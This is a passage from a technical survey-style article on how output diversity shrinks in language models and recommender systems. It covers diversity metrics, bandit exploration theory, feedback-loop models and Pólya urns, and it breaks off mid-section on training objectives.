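# Loss of output diversity in language models and recommender systems

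## What output diversity is and how it is measured

Output diversity is the variety in what a system produces when more than one output would be acceptable. Researchers study it in language models, which write text, and in recommender systems, which select the products, songs or posts a person sees. Both learn from data, and their outputs can be less varied than that data. Diversity collapse is a large drop in variety from a stated baseline.

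In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) gave Olmo 3, an openly released language model, 500 school mathematics problems sixteen times each. After the model's full training, the sixteen answers to a problem varied in meaning about as much as 1.3 completely different answers would. This makes no difference to someone who only wants the right number, but someone who wants to compare sixteen separate attempts gets little more than one.

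### Three claims that often run together

The complaint that AI output is all alike can mean that one model repeats itself, that different models resemble each other, or that a system narrows over time as it learns from its own effects. Each claim needs its own evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) calls sameness within one model "intra-model repetition" and sameness across models "inter-model homogeneity". Either can occur without the other. For example, if ten models write metaphors for time and each always uses a different one, every model repeats itself but no two are alike. If every model instead draws evenly on the same ten metaphors, no single model is repetitive, but a reader could not tell the models apart. Both cases produce ten metaphors in total, so that count can't distinguish them.

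Ecologists have the same problem with species spread over several sites. R. H. Whittaker called the variety within a site alpha diversity, the difference between sites beta diversity, and the total, which is alpha times beta, gamma diversity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models, treating each model as a site. If each of the ten models always uses a different metaphor, alpha is 1 and beta is 10, whereas if they all draw on the same ten metaphors, alpha is 10 and beta is 1.

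Showing that output diversity has fallen over time requires measurements from different dates. Fifty near-identical answers collected in one afternoon show that a model repeats itself, but not whether last year's version did so less. A comparison that ignores time can even get the direction of change wrong. Barlacchi (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated shoppers and music listeners who follow a recommender. The variety in what each person consumed could rise when people followed a larger share of the recommendations, but it fell over time when that share was held fixed.

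Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on one or a few of several good outputs. A single round of training can cause it. Model collapse is a separate problem that develops over generations, as developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. Rare cases disappear first, and then quality declines.

### How language models and recommenders learn

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can yield a different answer each time. Raising a setting called temperature increases the chance of drawing an unlikely token.

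A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its output keeps much of that text's variety in style, opinion and error. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples, so their range affects how varied its own answers are. One version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models.

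Preference optimisation starts from judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods usually include a penalty for departing from a reference model, most often the language model before preference optimisation.

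Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits problems whose answers can be checked. The model makes several attempts, an automatic check marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Every correct solution gets the same reward, whether it repeats a familiar method or uses a new one.

To build a recommender, developers fit a model to a record of past behaviour, such as purchases or plays. The model scores how likely each user is to want each item, and the system ranks the items for each user and shows the top of the list. *Alleviating the recommendation bias via rank aggregation* (2020) ranks only the items that the user has not yet collected. Users accept some suggestions and ignore others, their choices enter the record, and the cycle repeats when developers later retrain the model on the longer record.

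An item that a recommender system doesn't show gets few clicks, so the retrained model has little new evidence that users like it. This is a feedback loop, because the system's outputs shape the data it is next trained on. A greedy algorithm always shows the item with the highest current score, which is called exploitation. Exploration means showing an item of uncertain appeal to learn about it.

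### Entropy and the effective number

A simple way to measure variety is to sort outputs into kinds and look at the shares. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022), a survey, compares two systems that each recommend ten items on three subtopics. System A splits them 8, 1 and 1, and system B splits them 4, 3 and 3. A bare count gives three subtopics for both. Entropy takes account of the shares $p_i$:

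$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy, $H$, is zero when all outputs are of the same kind and highest when all kinds are equally common. System A's shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.64, which means little to most readers. Its exponential, $e^H$, is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of kinds, which is how many equally common kinds would be just as varied. System A has about 1.9 effective subtopics and system B has almost exactly 3.

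Very different distributions can have the same effective number. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from fifteen models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, the river accounted for 85%, and various rare alternatives made up the rest. The effective number for those 617 answers was 1.86, close to the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. Reports should therefore give the share of the most common kind alongside the effective number.

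Entropy also depends on what counts as a different kind of output. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) includes a version of entropy that groups outputs with the same meaning and is computed over the groups. Work on reinforcement learning more often reports entropy over the next token, which can be high even when entropy over solutions is zero. For example, a model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities at every step and still reach the same solution each time.

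### Embedding distance and the Vendi score

Free text does not come in predefined categories, so researchers measure its diversity by comparing wording or meaning. One old measure is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) divided by the total number of n-grams. It detects repeated phrasing but misses paraphrases. Many studies now use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. The embedding distance of a set of answers is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs.

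The choice of embedding model can determine the result. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares roughly 800 essays by people with the same number by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the average distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine ones. With an embedding of style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the machine ones. The prompt also affects the result, because answers to one question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

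Averaging brings a further problem, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out: the average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. In a large sample of equally common and wholly dissimilar kinds, going from two kinds to four moves the average distance from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen moves it only from 0.88 to 0.94. Their alternative extends the effective number to items that are partly alike. Take $n$ answers, write their pairwise similarities in an $n \times n$ table and divide every entry by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table are non-negative and add up to one, so they can play the part of shares:

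$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If every pair of answers is either identical or completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues are the shares of each kind of answer, so the split of 8, 1 and 1 again gives a score of 1.9. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 have eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15 and a score of about 1.5.

The score depends on how similar the answers are, so it can be much lower than the number of distinct ideas. Sixteen answers with sixteen different ideas score only about 3.9 if each pair has a similarity of 0.7. The score also depends on the embedding model, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same one. Some similarity functions have an adjustable width, and *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) notes that this width directly controls how sensitive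 the score is to clusters in the data. Sixteen unrelated strings of gibberish would score very high, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the score with a measure of quality.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these measures match human judgement. Eleven people labelled 105 pairs of answers as meaningfully different or not. The rank correlation with the majority label was 0.63 for a vocabulary measure, 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.28 for a measure that uses file compression. Language models acting as judges reached 0.90 to 0.94 when given a description of the differences that matter for each type of task. The study was small, but it suggests that embedding distance is usable, though fairly rough.

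The roughness of these measures affects the size of a result more than its direction. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the diversity gap between human and model ideas was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large on one embedding measure as on counts of categories. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports that embedding measures and model judges rank methods of creative generation in much the same order but agree less about individual outputs. Human ratings are also imperfect. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a training method that did relatively worse in human ratings than on the automatic measure, perhaps because people rate sets of bad stories low on variety.

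### Pass@k

For problems with checkable answers, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the usual way to estimate it. Draw $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

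The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. The programming model Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Variety helps when there are many tries. For one smaller version of the model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a single value of k can hide a difference between models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any try. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten tries A reaches 99.9% while B stays at 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve, which it does up to k = 256.

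At large values of k, though, a model can score well by lucky guessing. On one probability test whose answers took only 30 possible values, Dragoi and colleagues found that a model without any RLVR training on such problems scored 100% given 8,192 tries. They propose instead reporting the share of problems on which at least a given proportion of a model's answers are correct. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice tests to avoid rewarding lucky guesses, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) prefers a k between 2 and 32. Whatever the value of k, pass@k also does not measure variety among correct solutions, as *LUMOS* (2026) states, so a model with one reliable method gets the same score as a model with ten.

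### The Gini coefficient, and individual against aggregate diversity

Research on recommenders distinguishes individual diversity, the variety in what one person consumes, from aggregate diversity, the variety in what all users consume together. The crudest aggregate measure is catalogue coverage, the share of all items that the system recommends to at least one user. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) notes that an item counts in full even if the system recommends it only once. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, measures how unevenly recommendations or purchases are spread across items. *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives it as the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of items' counts, divided by the number of items times the total count. If three items receive 8, 1 and 1 recommendations, the coefficient is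 (7 + 7 + 0) / (3 × 10), or 0.47. If they receive 4, 3 and 3, it is 0.07. Zero means that all items receive the same number, and values near 1 mean that a few items receive almost all of them.

The result depends on which items one includes. If the catalogue holds seven more items that nobody bought, 0.47 becomes 0.84. The Gini coefficient across items also contains no information about who bought what, and there the individual and aggregate pictures can part ways. Take two users who make ten purchases each, and two items, A and B:

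| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 buys | 10 of A | 5 of A, 5 of B |
| User 2 buys | 10 of B | 5 of A, 5 of B |
| Effective number of items for each user | 1 | 2 |
| Items that both users buy | 0 | 2 |
| Effective number of items for both together | 2 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient across items | 0 | 0 |

Each user now has a more varied basket, but the two baskets have become identical and total demand is unchanged. If both users instead end up with seven of A and three of B, individual diversity still rises, from 1 to 1.84, while aggregate diversity falls from 2 to 1.84. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, report this kind of pattern in simulated online retail.

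The claim that recommenders reduce diversity is thus incomplete unless it specifies whose diversity. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) sorted 144 articles partly by the level at which each measured its outcome. They also warn that a fall in aggregate diversity need not mean more concentration. If a shop with ten equally popular items cuts its range to five equally popular ones, variety halves but the Gini coefficient across the items on sale stays at zero.

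### Wrong answers and baselines

Some of the variety in a base model's output consists of mistakes. Suppose a base model answers a problem sixteen times. It gets four answers right by algebra, four right by trial and error, and eight wrong in eight different ways. Counting each method and each mistake as a kind, the effective number is 8. If a tuned model is right every time and still splits its answers evenly between the two methods, the effective number falls to 2, but the model has lost only mistakes. If it solves the problem by algebra every time, the effective number falls to 1, and the model has also lost a valid method. The drop across all answers is similar in both cases, but among correct answers alone, the effective number stays at 2 in the first case and falls from 2 to 1 in the second.

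Karouzos and colleagues separate the two by computing embedding distance twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. On Olmo 3, the share of the drop that remained among correct answers ranged from under 10% on one programming test to 83% on an instruction-following test. The method needs an automatic check for correctness, so it cannot be applied to a poem or a piece of advice. Even where such checks exist, how much variety is desirable depends on the task. Jain and colleagues contrast asking for the largest Spanish-speaking country, where every answer should be the same, with asking for any Spanish-speaking country, where many answers would do.

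A diversity score also needs a baseline. Most people would complete the phrase "as busy as a" with the same word, so a model that does the same has not collapsed. Comparing a model with its base model isolates the effect of post-training, although the base model's errors inflate its variety. Comparing it with human answers to the same prompt shows whether its output is less varied than people's. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) argues that scores for model output alone cannot show whether people's ideas converge more when they share a model than they ordinarily would. The choice of baseline underlies several current disagreements, including the one between Schaeffer and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues over how similar language models are to each other. For a recommender, the natural baseline is what the same people would have consumed without it. Nobody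 can observe that directly, so researchers have to simulate it or withhold recommendations from some users at random.

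## Mathematical results on learning from one's own choices

The standard mathematical model of a system that learns from the results of its own choices is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. In the basic version, set out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm chooses one option, called an arm, from a fixed list in each of $T$ rounds. It then receives a random reward between 0 and 1, whose average depends only on the option chosen. On a news site, the options could be headlines, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

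The algorithm sees only the reward of the option it chose. A news site, for example, cannot find out whether a reader would have clicked on a different headline. Some problems are easier because the rewards of the other options are also visible. An investor who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how all the others did.

Researchers score a bandit algorithm by its regret, which is the average reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time:

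$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the option chosen in round $t$. Linear regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the algorithm keeps losing about the same amount per round however long it runs. If regret is sublinear, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Most theorems in this field are about whether an algorithm's regret is linear or sublinear.

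### How a greedy algorithm gets stuck

Suppose that option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.5. The algorithm tries each once and from then on always chooses the option with the higher average so far, picking at random if they tie. The opening tries can go four ways:

| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | 0.3 | The algorithm chooses A for ever |
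| fails | succeeds | 0.2 | The algorithm chooses B for ever |
| fails | fails | 0.2 | It picks at random until one option succeeds, then keeps that one |
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.3 | It may switch several times before it settles on either |

In the second row, A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B will fail about half the time from now on, but its one success keeps its average above 0. A is therefore never tried again, and its average stays at 0. The estimate for B becomes very accurate, while the estimate for A still rests on a single unlucky try.

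A run that gets stuck on B loses 0.1 clicks per round, or about 1,000 clicks in 10,000 rounds. The second row alone contributes a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of this, so regret averages at least 0.02 per round and its total grows linearly with the number of rounds. In the third row, B succeeds first with probability 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, which brings the total chance of ending on the worse option to at least 0.29.

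An algorithm's average regret doesn't show how much its runs differ. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two options that succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.1. In at least 81% of runs, the greedy algorithm loses nothing after the opening tries. In at least 1%, it keeps choosing the worse option and loses an average of 0.8 per round, so its average regret over all runs still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

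More opening tries help less than one might expect. The chance that ten tries of A all fail is only about one in ten thousand, but A doesn't have to fail every time. It is enough for A's opening average to be so low that B's average never drops below it. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that with $N_0$ opening tries of each option and a gap $\Delta$ between their averages, the greedy algorithm never returns to the better option with a probability of at least the order of

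$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\, e^{-c N_0 \Delta^2}$$

where $c$ is a constant. (The proof assumes that neither average is very close to 0 or 1.) While $N_0$ is small compared with $1/\Delta^2$, which is 100 for a gap of 0.1, the exponential factor hardly matters, and four times as many opening tries only halve the guaranteed chance of failure. Nor does any fixed amount of testing solve the problem in general. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) includes a proof that for every fixed exploration budget followed by greedy choice, there is some bandit problem on which regret is linear.

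Starting from sensible beliefs instead of opening tries doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose that the algorithm expects option 1 to pay 0.6 and option 2 to pay 0.5, that these expectations are correct on average, and that it updates them by Bayes' rule. Banihashem and colleagues show that it never tries option 2 in at least 10% of cases. The argument is short:

1. Let $Z$ be the expected advantage of option 1, given everything seen so far. It starts at 0.1.
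2. Correct updating can move $Z$ up or down, but its average over all possible histories stays at 0.1.
3. Stop each history at the moment the algorithm first tries option 2. A greedy algorithm does that only when $Z$ is zero or negative.
4. The histories in which it never tries option 2 must therefore supply the whole average of 0.1. $Z$ can't exceed 1, so these histories have a total probability of at least 0.1.

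In some of those cases option 2 was better. Regret is again linear if the prior beliefs leave every combination of averages possible (more exactly, if their joint density stays above some positive minimum).

The same mathematics applies to a crowd of shoppers who each read all the earlier reviews and buy whatever looks best. People who come back several times have a reason to explore for their own benefit, which would also supply information to everyone else. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies this case, motivated partly by users of AI systems who try several prompts and share their experience. In its main model, each user makes a fixed number of choices between two options, with a small penalty per try, and plans them optimally. Learning still fails with positive probability, however large the fixed number is, because each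 user stops exploring when it no longer benefits that user, which is too early for the crowd.

### Which structured problems defeat the greedy algorithm

In the examples so far, trying one option gives no information about the other. Real options are often related, so trying one song gives some information about similar songs. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, determined exactly when such relations allow the greedy algorithm to succeed, for any problem with finitely many possible sets of average rewards.

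The answer depends on whether the problem has a decoy. Take A and B again, with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, and suppose the algorithm is stuck on B. It knows by now that B pays 0.5. If it also knows in advance that the two averages add up to 1.1, it can work out that A pays 0.6 and switch. If it has no such knowledge, A might just as well pay 0.4. In that imaginary world B really is the best option, and choosing B produces exactly the same rewards as in the real world, so no number of further rounds can tell the two worlds apart. The imaginary world is the decoy. Formally, let $f^*$ be the true reward function, with best option $a^*$. A decoy is another function $f_{dec}$ that the algorithm considers possible, with a different best option $a_{dec}$, such that

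$$f_{dec}(a_{dec}) = f^*(a_{dec}) < f^*(a^*)$$

If there is no decoy, the greedy algorithm's regret grows at most logarithmically with time, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the algorithm starts by trying each option once, it has a positive probability of choosing $a_{dec}$ forever after.

Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost all instances of linear bandits, where the reward is a weighted sum of an option's known features, and of Lipschitz bandits, where similar options must have similar rewards. Decoys were no less common when rewards followed a polynomial curve. The structure engineers usually assume is thus not enough on its own to rule out decoys.

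The theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure is positive but can be extremely small, since it falls exponentially as the number of options grows or as the possible reward values get closer together. Without a decoy, the greedy algorithm has sublinear regret, but so does any algorithm that stops choosing options it has confidently identified as inferior.

### When exploration comes free

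Other theorems favour the greedy algorithm, and they concern conditions that many recommenders meet at least in part. A large catalogue is one. With two options, a single unlucky try can rule out the only good one, but if a hundred options are nearly as good as the best, bad luck would have to strike all hundred. Jedor and colleagues make this precise. For $K$ options, of which $N_\varepsilon$ are within $\varepsilon$ of the best, regret is at most

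$$T e^{-N_\varepsilon \varepsilon^2/2} + 3\varepsilon T + \frac{6K}{\varepsilon} + \sum_{k} \Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the gap between option $k$ and the best. The first term covers the risk that every near-best option looks bad, and it shrinks quickly as their number grows. The second is the price of settling for an option that is slightly worse than the best, and the rest is the cost of trying out the field. In a huge catalogue whose averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a greedy algorithm that first picks a random sample of roughly $T^{3/5}$ options has regret of roughly $T^{4/5}$, which is sublinear.

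This is not the best possible rate, but the greedy algorithm can still do better over short periods, because it has settled on a good option while a more careful algorithm is still trying others. For one problem with a continuous range of options, its guarantee was better than that of a leading alternative up to about 12,000 rounds. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) attributes the advantage to the fact that algorithms that explore lose reward throughout every run, whereas a greedy algorithm loses heavily only in the runs where it settles on a worse option. None of this preserves variety, because the greedy algorithm still ends up with one option out of thousands, and the free exploration only makes that option likely to be a good one.

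Varied users can also do the work of exploration. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm sees some features of each user before it chooses, and it learns how those features predict the reward of each option. Suppose it underrates a folk song in general. Some listeners will have features that make the folk song look like the best choice even so, and their responses correct the estimate. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, call the necessary condition covariate diversity. If $X$ is the list of a user's features, there must be a constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that for every direction $u$,

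$$\lambda_{min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0$$

where $\lambda_{min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. In words, however one divides the users in two with a flat cut through the origin, those on each side still vary in every feature. With two options and rewards that are linear in the features, the greedy algorithm's regret then grows at the best possible rate.

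Without covariate diversity, or with more than two options, Bastani and colleagues can guarantee this only with some probability. They therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts out greedy, tests statistically whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and begins to explore only if they are not.

Researchers disagree about how often the condition holds in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite other researchers' comparison on 524 datasets, in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400. Jedor and colleagues doubt that contexts are diverse enough in many practical settings, and prefer to rely on large numbers of options. The results of Slivkins and colleagues partly explain the disagreement. When rewards are linear in the features, sufficiently diverse users keep the greedy algorithm from failing, because what it learns from one kind of user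 applies to all the others. If the algorithm may assume only that similar users like similar things, decoys are again the common case.

So the positive and negative theorems are compatible. The negative ones mostly describe what happens in the long run with few options or interchangeable users. A service with a million songs and a million different listeners may be far from those conditions, while a service choosing among three home page layouts is much closer to them.

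### Algorithms that explore on purpose

The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ the algorithm picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest average. In the run that was stuck on B, setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ makes the algorithm try A in about 5% of rounds, and A's average moves towards 0.6 until it overtakes B's. After that the algorithm keeps trying B in 5% of rounds, which adds 0.005 to expected regret each round. With a constant $\varepsilon$, regret therefore still grows linearly, though much more slowly. Lowering $\varepsilon$ over time fixes this, but the best schedule depends on the gap between the options, which nobody knows in advance.

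Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms direct exploration to the options with the least data. They add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average and choose the highest total. In one common version, the score of option $a$ in round $t$ is

$$\hat{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(1 + t \ln^2 t)}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is its average so far and $n_a$ the number of times the algorithm has tried it. Suppose that after 100 rounds A still had its one failed try, while B averaged about 0.5 over 99 tries. A's score would be 0 + 3.9 and B's would be 0.5 + 0.4, so the algorithm would choose A. In fact it would have gone back to A long before then. The bonus falls as an option collects tries and creeps up while the option waits, so the algorithm never drops anything permanently but returns to poor options more and more rarely.

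The slow growth of the bonus with time is essential. Banihashem and colleagues (2023) considered shoppers whose optimism has a fixed strength $\eta$. The chance of never returning to the better option falls exponentially in $\eta$ but stays above zero, so regret remains linear. Pessimistic shoppers, who subtract a penalty for uncertainty, have no better guarantee than greedy ones. However, if even a small share of shoppers are optimistic enough, their purchases produce the reviews that everyone else needs.

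Thompson sampling explores by drawing at random from what the algorithm believes. For rewards of 0 or 1 it works as follows:

1. Give each option two counts, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$.
2. For each option, draw a random number from the Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the results so far.
3. Choose the option with the highest draw.
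4. Add one to that option's $\alpha$ if it succeeds and to its $\beta$ if it fails, then go back to step 2.

After the unlucky opening, A has the distribution Beta(1, 2) and B has Beta(2, 1). A's draw is higher than B's with probability 1/6, so A has a 1/6 chance of being chosen in the next round, compared with zero under the greedy algorithm. As results come in, the distributions narrow, and a truly worse option almost never has the higher draw.

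UCB and Thompson sampling keep regret to the order of $\ln T / \Delta$ for a fixed gap $\Delta$, which is essentially the best any algorithm can do. Each choice of B adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so they choose B on the order of $\ln T / \Delta^2$ times. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 1,400 times, up to a constant factor. B's share of all choices tends to zero as $T$ grows. An algorithm that explores near-optimally therefore ends up choosing one option nearly all the time, as does a greedy algorithm that got stuck. Over their latest thousand choices, both may have an effective number of options close to 1.

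Narrowing is a fault only when it happens before the system has enough evidence about the alternatives. Narrowing alone is therefore not evidence of a fault, and neither is falling entropy during a language model's reinforcement learning. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether the system narrowed too early, but the number of times it tried each rejected option is a useful clue. Testing some rejected options again would settle the question, which requires a live experiment on a working service.

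### Loops that change the user

All of this assumes that an option's average reward stays fixed. But a listener who hears the same song every day may tire of it or come to love it. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (2026) proves that when past choices affect later rewards, even a greedy algorithm that knows the true model can have linear regret, whether repetition lowers rewards or raises them. In these examples, the regret arises because the algorithm takes the best immediate reward and ignores how that choice affects later rewards.

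*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models the case where exposure changes a user's interests. Interest in item $a$ at time $t$ is a number $\mu_t(a)$, positive if the user likes the item and negative if they dislike it. The system shows the user a few items, and the user clicks on each one with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\mu_t(a)})$. If the user clicks on an item, their interest in it rises by a small step $\delta(a)$; otherwise it falls by the same amount.

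With a step of 0.01, an item at interest 0 is equally likely to go up or down. At interest 1 the click probability is 0.73, so interest rises by 0.0046 per showing on average, and at interest −1 it falls by as much. Any departure from zero therefore tends to grow. Jiang and colleagues call the user's interests degenerate if their distance from the starting point, $\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert$, becomes arbitrarily large. They prove two versions for an item that the system keeps showing for ever:

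- **Weak degeneracy.** Interest reaches arbitrarily extreme values, though it may come back in between. It is enough that there is some threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling, plus a technical continuity condition.
- **Strong degeneracy.** Interest goes off to plus or minus infinity and stays away. This also requires that single steps have a maximum size, and that at extreme values the average step points outward by at least some fixed amount.

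The theorems depend on the assumption of an outward push. In a simpler version without randomness, where $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$, interest grows exponentially if $k$ is positive but converges to $-b/k$ if $k$ is between −2 and 0. Which case better describes real interests is an empirical question that the theorems do not resolve.

When a user's interests degenerate, the recommender's design affects how fast. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user for 5,000 time steps, with five of 100 items shown at a time. Interests degenerated fastest under a system that always showed the items with the largest steps, followed in order by a system that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five, Thompson sampling, UCB, and random selection. Every system except the random one quickly narrowed to showing about five items. An accurate model speeds up degeneration because it picks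 the items the user is most likely to click on, and each click strengthens the interest that led to it.

The link between accuracy and faster degeneration has an exception. Adding a little random error to the perfectly informed system made interests degenerate faster, although larger errors slowed degeneration. Without error, the system kept showing the items that happened to start at the top of its list, whereas a little error led it to show items whose appeal grew more quickly. The claim that the most accurate system causes the fastest degeneration therefore depends on the assumption that the items whose appeal grows fastest eventually reach the top of the list.

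Random exploration slows degeneration but can't stop it while the catalogue is fixed, because the system still shows every item repeatedly. A growing catalogue can stop it if new items arrive at least in proportion to time, because the system can then limit how often it shows each item, which keeps any interest from drifting without limit. With slower growth, some item must be shown infinitely often. Growth helps only if the system shows the new items, and in the simulations both of the fully informed systems degenerated at every growth rate. UCB, which always shows new items first, almost stopped degenerating even when the catalogue grew only with the square root of time, while Thompson sampling needed growth in proportion to time.

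How much of this applies to real users depends on whether their interests fade. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) extended the model to include random day-to-day variation in interest and occasional resets, in which a user loses interest in an item and starts afresh. The random variation did not prevent the loop, provided that it averaged out to zero, but the resets limited how far interest could grow. With an average step of 0.005 and a 1% chance of a complete reset at each step, the paper's formula caps expected interest at about 0.5, where it would otherwise grow without limit. People do forget songs and finish projects, so the version of the model with unlimited growth is best read as describing the direction in which the loop pushes interests.

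### Random shares and takeover by one item

A feedback loop can also make some items more popular than others even when the items are equally good and their users never change. The classic example is George Pólya's urn model. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the colours stand for two songs and the draws for plays, the chance of playing a song next is its share of past plays.

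The red share fluctuates at first and then settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In one run in five, one of the songs ends up with more than 90% of the plays, although the songs differ only in early luck. The settled shares look like a stable measure of quality, and only a second run from the start, with a different result, would show that they are not.

With a slightly stronger loop, one song gets every play from some point on, instead of the shares settling at a random value in between. Chance decides which song. This happens if the chance of playing a song is proportional to the square of its past plays, as it might be when a ranking gives popular songs extra prominence. A song with 90 plays out of 100 then gets the next play with a probability of 98.8% instead of 90%. In the extreme case, the system always shows the most-played song, so the first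 song to take the lead gets every later play.

Exploration has different effects under the two rules. Suppose 10% of plays are random picks between the songs. Under the proportional rule, a song with share $x$ gets the next play with probability $0.9x + 0.05$, which is closer to one half than $x$ is, so the shares drift very slowly back towards equality. The total number of plays must grow about a thousandfold to halve the remaining imbalance. Under the squared rule, an even split is unstable, and the leading song settles at about 95% of plays. The random picks prevent a complete takeover, but the other song gets little more than the 5% of plays that they give it directly.

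## Mathematical results on what training objectives reward

The loops in the bandit and urn models arise because a system learns only from the options it chooses. Much of a language model's training has no such loop, because developers fix the text in advance and the model's predictions do not change it. Such training can still narrow a model's output if a narrow model scores best on the training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises.

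### Log loss, squared error and expected reward

Developers train base models with log loss, and usually do the same in supervised fine-tuning. For each example the loss is $-\ln q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the examples follow a distribution $p$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

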